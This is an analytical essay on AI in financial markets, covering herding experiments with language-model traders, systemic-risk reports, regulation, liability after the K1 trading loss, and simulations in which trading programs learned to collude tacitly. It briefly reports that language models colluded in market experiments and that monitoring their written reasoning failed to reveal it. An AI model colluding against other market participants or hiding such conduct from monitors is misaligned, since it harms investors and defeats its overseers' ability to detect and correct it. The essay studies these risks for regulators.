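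In the formula, the effect of adding AI depends on 1 − *p*, the chance that a human fails to get out. In futures markets, where investors already sell through fast programs, *p* may be close to 1, and AI would then change little. The danger would be greater in markets where people still act slowly. The prediction that a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is a reasonable argument about technology, but it does not follow from the model, which does not measure time because each investor chooses only once. The paper also cites the 2010 study for the claim that fast programs withdrew together, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern.

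### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

A Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), offers some experimental evidence that at first seems more reassuring. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four language models as the traders: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

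The traders dealt in an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each could see earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, they had to say what they would do if it was good and if it was bad. Hansen and Lee called a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. A trader was herding if they would follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of the signal.

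In the simpler version, every trade moved the price enough to reflect the information behind it, so following the signal was always best. The AI models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price adjusted too slowly, and copying earlier traders could be profitable. The models never herded and followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

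But the gap in herding was small. The professionals herded in only about 6% of decisions in the second version. More often, 16.5% of the time, they refused to trade whichever signal they received. The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give an example in which the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought on either signal.

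In this version, the researchers told the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A bank has an obvious financial reason to give its software similar guidance. The models could also be fragile. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong when a red signal meant good news and green meant bad, although the more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the study's design.

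The two papers study different reasons traders might act alike, so these results do not refute Danielsson and Uthemann. In the experiment, each trader had a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals made a variety of trades. In a real market, many firms may buy the same data and use similar models. If every AI trader in the second version had received the same bad signal, at least 97% would have sold, without copying anyone. The stock funds of August 2007 had a similar problem, since they held the same shares without having agreed to.

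The type of AI can also affect financial stability. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) interviewed the researcher Sophia Kazinnik about an experiment that compared language models with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The language models stayed closer to economic theory and did not overreact. Kazinnik considered them safer, but warned that changing only the type of AI could produce completely different outcomes. Lin's term "financial artificial intelligence" does not distinguish between these types.

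European officials have been studying the same risks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, and its scientific advisers have reported on whether AI could create or amplify them (ESRB, 2025). In *AI and Systemic Risk*, their own summary of the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two ESRB colleagues list features of AI that could do so, including speed, similar models and excessive trust. They also worry about dependence on a few AI providers, a broader version of Lin's point about databases. They do not estimate how likely any of these dangers is. ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) calls for a "thoughtful and measured" response.

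The advisers' proposals include better circuit breakers, the automatic pauses that worked in Chicago in 2010. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that such pauses have contained fast trading programs, but fear that more adaptive AI could learn to predict them. A program that predicted a pause after a six-point fall might sell after a five-point fall, and if many programs did the same, they would trigger the pause sooner.

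## Lin's recommendations and the question of who is accountable

Lin asks governments and firms to act on cybersecurity, competition and the social purpose of finance, but mostly leaves the details to them. His recommendations are more general than the circuit breaker that steadied the market in 2010, which had a specific trigger, a six-point limit.

### What became of the three recommendations

Lin argues for government action on cybersecurity because a firm that pays for better security gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a bank could spend $10 million to prevent $15 million of expected losses, of which $6 million would fall on the bank and $9 million on its trading partners. The spending would save the system $5 million overall, but the bank would be $4 million worse off. Lin asks policymakers to "think creatively" about incentives for firms to make such investments.

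The European Union imposed legal duties instead. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and investment firms to manage their technology risks, test their defences and report serious incidents. It also covers suppliers, which Lin had identified as a weak point. European supervisors can inspect technology companies they designate as critical, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Act fits Lin's diagnosis well, but it relies much less on voluntary cooperation than his recommendations do.

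Lin fears that data will protect the firms that hold it from competition. A lender with more records can make better predictions and win more customers, who then supply more records. He wants policymakers to be "more watchful, thoughtful, and action-oriented", but doesn't say whether they should break up such firms, restrict their use of data or make them share it.

The CFPB chose sharing in October 2024, when it issued a rule requiring banks to pass a customer's records, free of charge, to any company the customer authorised. Banking groups sued immediately, and under new leadership the agency decided to reconsider the rule. The largest banks had been due to comply by 1 April 2026, but in October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering.

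Even in full force, the rule would have solved only part of the problem Lin describes. It would have helped customers switch banks by letting a new lender see about two years of their transactions. But a rival that wants to train a lending model needs the histories of many borrowers, including those who defaulted, and few borrowers would have a reason to share their records.

Lin's third recommendation starts with the people who work in finance. He thought they would remain critical "for now" because of their judgment and their understanding of other people, and that AI would be their ally. According to the House Financial Services Committee's 2019 memo, AI can help an analyst who negotiates deals work better, but software can replace one who mainly downloads data and compiles reports. The memo also relayed the banking industry's position that AI would support compliance staff, not replace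 them.

Banks and their analysts have since become less reassuring about jobs. In January 2026, newspapers reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that European banks would cut roughly 200,000 jobs by 2030, about a tenth of the staff at the banks it studied. It expected many of the cuts in back offices, risk management and compliance. The forecast could prove wrong, and banks also cut staff for other reasons, such as closing branches. Still, it suggests that AI is the "ally" Lin describes more for the people who keep their jobs than for the workforce as a whole.

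### Bainbridge's criticism

Lin had heard the complaint about missing details before. *The New Investor Cliffhanger* (Bainbridge, 2013) was a friendly but severe response to Lin's *The New Investor* by Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA. Bainbridge praised the article's research and clear writing, then counted eleven "cliffhangers", large issues that Lin raised and left open. He recalled a colleague's joking advice that a successful law professor should take an obscure little problem, exaggerate it and solve it. Lin, he wrote, had picked many big problems and had "not yet solved any of them".

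Bainbridge gave flash crashes as one example. Lin warned that a bigger one might come but did not discuss how regulators might respond. Bainbridge also rejected the claim that "we are all cyborgs", arguing that most ordinary people invested through pension and mutual funds and never used fast trading technology. That point is weaker now, because automated advisers have since brought investment software to ordinary savers' phones.

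He was most frustrated by Lin's treatment of the "reasonable investor", the imaginary person American courts use to decide whether a company has withheld something important. Lin persuaded him that the idea needed rethinking but gave courts no new definition.

In reply to this point, Lin (2013) proposed in *Vistas of Finance* that the law could recognise a category of "cyborg investor", defined by minimum levels of computing power, trading speed and financial sophistication. The category might be a subset of "accredited investors", the wealthy or professional investors whom American law already treats separately. Regulators could then let companies disclose more information, and more kinds of it, because machines would be reading it.

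This is a real but small proposal. Lin left the exact definition to future research, and extra disclosure would not help prevent a crash or a cyberattack. It might also widen the gap between investors who have such machines and those who don't.

The rest of Lin's reply is about timing, because big financial laws usually follow disasters. The Great Depression led to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, the Enron and WorldCom scandals to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act. Frightened lawmakers tend to overestimate the last danger and write blunt rules that soon become outdated. Lin wanted them to use a crisis to study the system and then act on evidence. This is sensible advice about how to make rules, but it doesn't answer Bainbridge's question about which rules to make.

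Most of the criticism also fits the 2019 essay. The cyborg investor does not reappear in it, and Lin's recommendations are that people be creative, watchful or vigilant. Lin does explain that part of the difficulty is conflicting goals, since a rule that makes markets more transparent may make them less efficient. The criticism is weakest on biased data, because a lender can put Lin's questions about who produced the data, when and why to practical use. A short symposium essay can also be useful as a survey, and Bainbridge granted that even the much longer article was useful in that way.

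William Bratton, who reviewed *The New Investor* for Jotwell in October 2013, disagreed with Lin about the technology. He thought Lin "likes this stuff more than he fears it". Lin had compared the new investor to the "intelligent investor" of Benjamin Graham, who taught people to buy shares for their long-term value. Graham's generation distinguished good investment from potentially destructive speculation. Bratton considered algorithmic and high-frequency trading speculation, so he saw fewer benefits to set against the risks. He called this a comment, not a criticism, and it also applies to the 2019 essay, where Lin says that machines often trade "better, cheaper, and faster" than people but doesn't ask how much of that trading is useful to anyone else.

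### A $20 million loss

The 2019 essay has very little on who should answer for a machine's mistakes. Lin notes in a passage about cybersecurity that many systems are black boxes, but he draws no conclusion about blame.

A lawsuit had already raised the question of who is accountable. Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had hired the investment firm Tyndaris to trade for him with an AI system called K1. The system scanned news and social media to judge investors' mood and predict American share prices. In February 2018 it lost more than $20 million in a day. Li sued Tyndaris for about $23 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, and Tyndaris sued him for $3 million in unpaid fees. The House memo used the case to illustrate how hard it is to assign responsibility, and quoted a Stanford law professor, who said "investors want someone to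 blame" when algorithms go astray.

Li alleged that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do, and Tyndaris's lawyers replied that nobody had guaranteed a profit. A court can decide that kind of dispute from emails, presentations and test results, without determining how K1 chose its trades. The two sides reportedly settled before trial, so the court never ruled on when a firm is liable for its AI's trading decisions.

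### Programs that learned to collude

The law is harder to apply when nobody made a false promise and the programs did something nobody planned. Dou and Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania and Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology simulated such a case in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulation, several trading programs are given an asset's value and trade the asset repeatedly alongside people who buy and sell for other reasons. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

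A simplified example shows what they have to gain. Two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $112. Every unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. The table gives the first trader's profit.

| | Second trader buys 3 | Second trader buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| First trader buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Each trader earns more that day by buying 4, whatever the other does, so competing traders both buy 4 and earn $16 each. If both bought only 3, they would earn $18 each, and the price would stay further from the asset's real value. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if traders hold back and so earn more than they would under competition, even though each could briefly gain by trading more.

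The programs reached such outcomes in two ways, one of which occurred in calm markets, where the last price showed fairly clearly whether all the programs had held back. They learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. A program that stopped holding back therefore set off a period of fierce competition that cost all of them money, itself included. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

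In noisy markets, where random trades hid what the others were doing, the programs colluded through "artificial stupidity". They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Kazinnik had compared with language models. After each trade, a program updates its estimate of how good that action is. Leaving out the value of future trades, the rule is:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

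α sets how quickly past results lose weight in the program's estimates. Suppose α is 0.1, and a program correctly estimates that buying 4 units is worth $20 and buying 3 is worth $18. Then a burst of random buying pushes up the price, and the program loses $10 on a purchase of 4. Its new estimate for buying 4 is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) = $17. Buying 3 now looks better, so the program switches and seldom buys 4 again, which leaves the estimate uncorrected. A lucky profit has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps buying 4 and later results bring the estimate back down. If every program makes this error, they all buy less and all earn more.

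Calm and noisy markets also have different losers. According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the extra profit in calm markets comes mainly from investors who ignore new information, such as amateurs who bet that a price will return to its usual level, while in noisy markets it comes from those who trade at random. Prices become less informative in both cases. This supports Bratton's doubts, because defenders of automated trading claim better prices as one of its main benefits.

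This shows that such collusion can happen, but it isn't evidence that it does. All the programs in the main experiments used the same simple algorithm with the same settings, and Dou and colleagues concede that real trading systems may work differently. The choice of algorithm matters a good deal. In a pricing game between two firms, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) found that programs that learn to drop actions with poor average results settled on competitive prices, unlike Q-learning programs. The research review in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that language models have colluded in several market experiments, though less when the models differed from one another. It also cites a study in which monitoring the models' written reasoning failed to reveal the collusion.

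### Why intent is a problem

Under American antitrust law, prosecutors look for an agreement between competitors, which they usually prove with messages or other signs of a shared plan. These programs exchange no messages. Market manipulation usually requires intent to mislead. Joe Hall, a partner at Lin's former law firm, argued that AI agents directly threaten this doctrine because it depends on someone meaning to deceive other traders (Davis Polk, 2026). In the example, each program buys three units of an underpriced asset, which is legal and looks ordinary.

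The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) doubts that there is any wrongdoing to punish. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he asks how there could be "secret agreements without agreements". He has a point about the word "collusion", and a firm's lawyers would probably argue the same thing in court. But the cost to other investors is the same whatever it is called, so the legal question is whether to prohibit the outcome as well as the agreement.

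Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, considers the gap in manipulation law "serious and imminent" and makes a provisional case for reform. Regulators have some tools that don't require proving what a program intended. According to Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026), existing duties to supervise staff and systems, keep records and advertise honestly apply to AI, and regulators have brought cases over poor supervision of automated tools. A firm could be liable under these rules if it left a trading program unwatched, but probably not if it watched the program carefully and saw only ordinary trades.

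### Making a manager responsible

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, offer a specific answer, which Lin's essay lacks. They would make particular managers personally responsible for a firm's AI, in some cases with help from an independent review committee. These measures would add to banks' existing "three lines of defence": the staff who take risks, the departments that check them, and the auditors who check both. Britain has a similar system for senior bankers, whom regulators can penalise if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

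This approach avoids much of the black-box problem. A manager may be unable to explain why a program made a trade, but can say who tested it, what limits it had and who could switch it off. At a firm like Tyndaris, the manager would have had to check the sales claims against the test results before a client invested.

It would work less well against collusion. The responsible manager would see a cautious program with steady profits and have little reason to complain, because the harm comes from how several firms' programs interact. A review committee could at least ask whether competitors had bought the same system from the same supplier, since Dou and Goldstein found that similar algorithms make collusion easier.

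### Lin's 2025 proposals

Lin returned to these questions in an article for the *Ohio State Law Journal*. In his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, he describes "too opaque to understand" as a systemic risk alongside "too fast to stop", a new version of "too fast to save". He gave black boxes one sentence in 2019, but now explains that a machine with a goal may find illegal ways to reach it that its owners never notice, which makes faults hard to predict or correct.

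His main remedy is tougher enforcement against brokers, asset managers and similar firms, with leniency for those that try to prevent misconduct. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes his model, the "culpability score" in the federal sentencing guidelines for companies. A company starts with five points. Aggravating factors add points, and an effective compliance programme subtracts three. With a base fine of $10 million, reducing the score from five to two lowers the fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Because a firm can see roughly how much its precautions would save, this is much closer to a usable incentive than anything in the 2019 essay.

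Some scholars object that "regulation by enforcement" is unpredictable because firms learn the rules only when a regulator punishes someone, and two firms may receive different penalties for the same conduct. Lin accepts the concern and says that "clear, publicly disclosed guidance" should accompany the penalties. He prefers the case-by-case approach because legislation is slow and the technology changes quickly. His reply is reasonable, but as the guidance becomes more detailed, it increasingly resembles the ordinary rules he considers too slow.

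A culpability score also applies only after someone has proved a violation. Lin recognises that black-box systems act without a guilty mind, but a bigger fine does not help a prosecutor who cannot show intent. He also says that regulators have outdated technology and small budgets and lose experienced staff to the industry, yet his plan depends on them to investigate complicated cases one at a time.

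Lin recommends that ordinary investors hold diversified investments for the long term. This protects them well against a fake announcement about a single company and keeps them out of the short-term bets that made amateurs easy targets in the calm-market simulations. But it does not make prices more accurate or help a pension fund that has to sell during a crash.

Lin also wants regulators to add AI risks to their stress tests, which check whether a financial firm could survive a severe shock. A test might feed a firm AI-generated false data and record how its systems react. Regulators could go further and run several firms' trading programs together in a simulated market, much as Dou and colleagues did with their own programs. This might reveal collusion that no manager could see from inside one firm, and regulators could require a change without proving intent.
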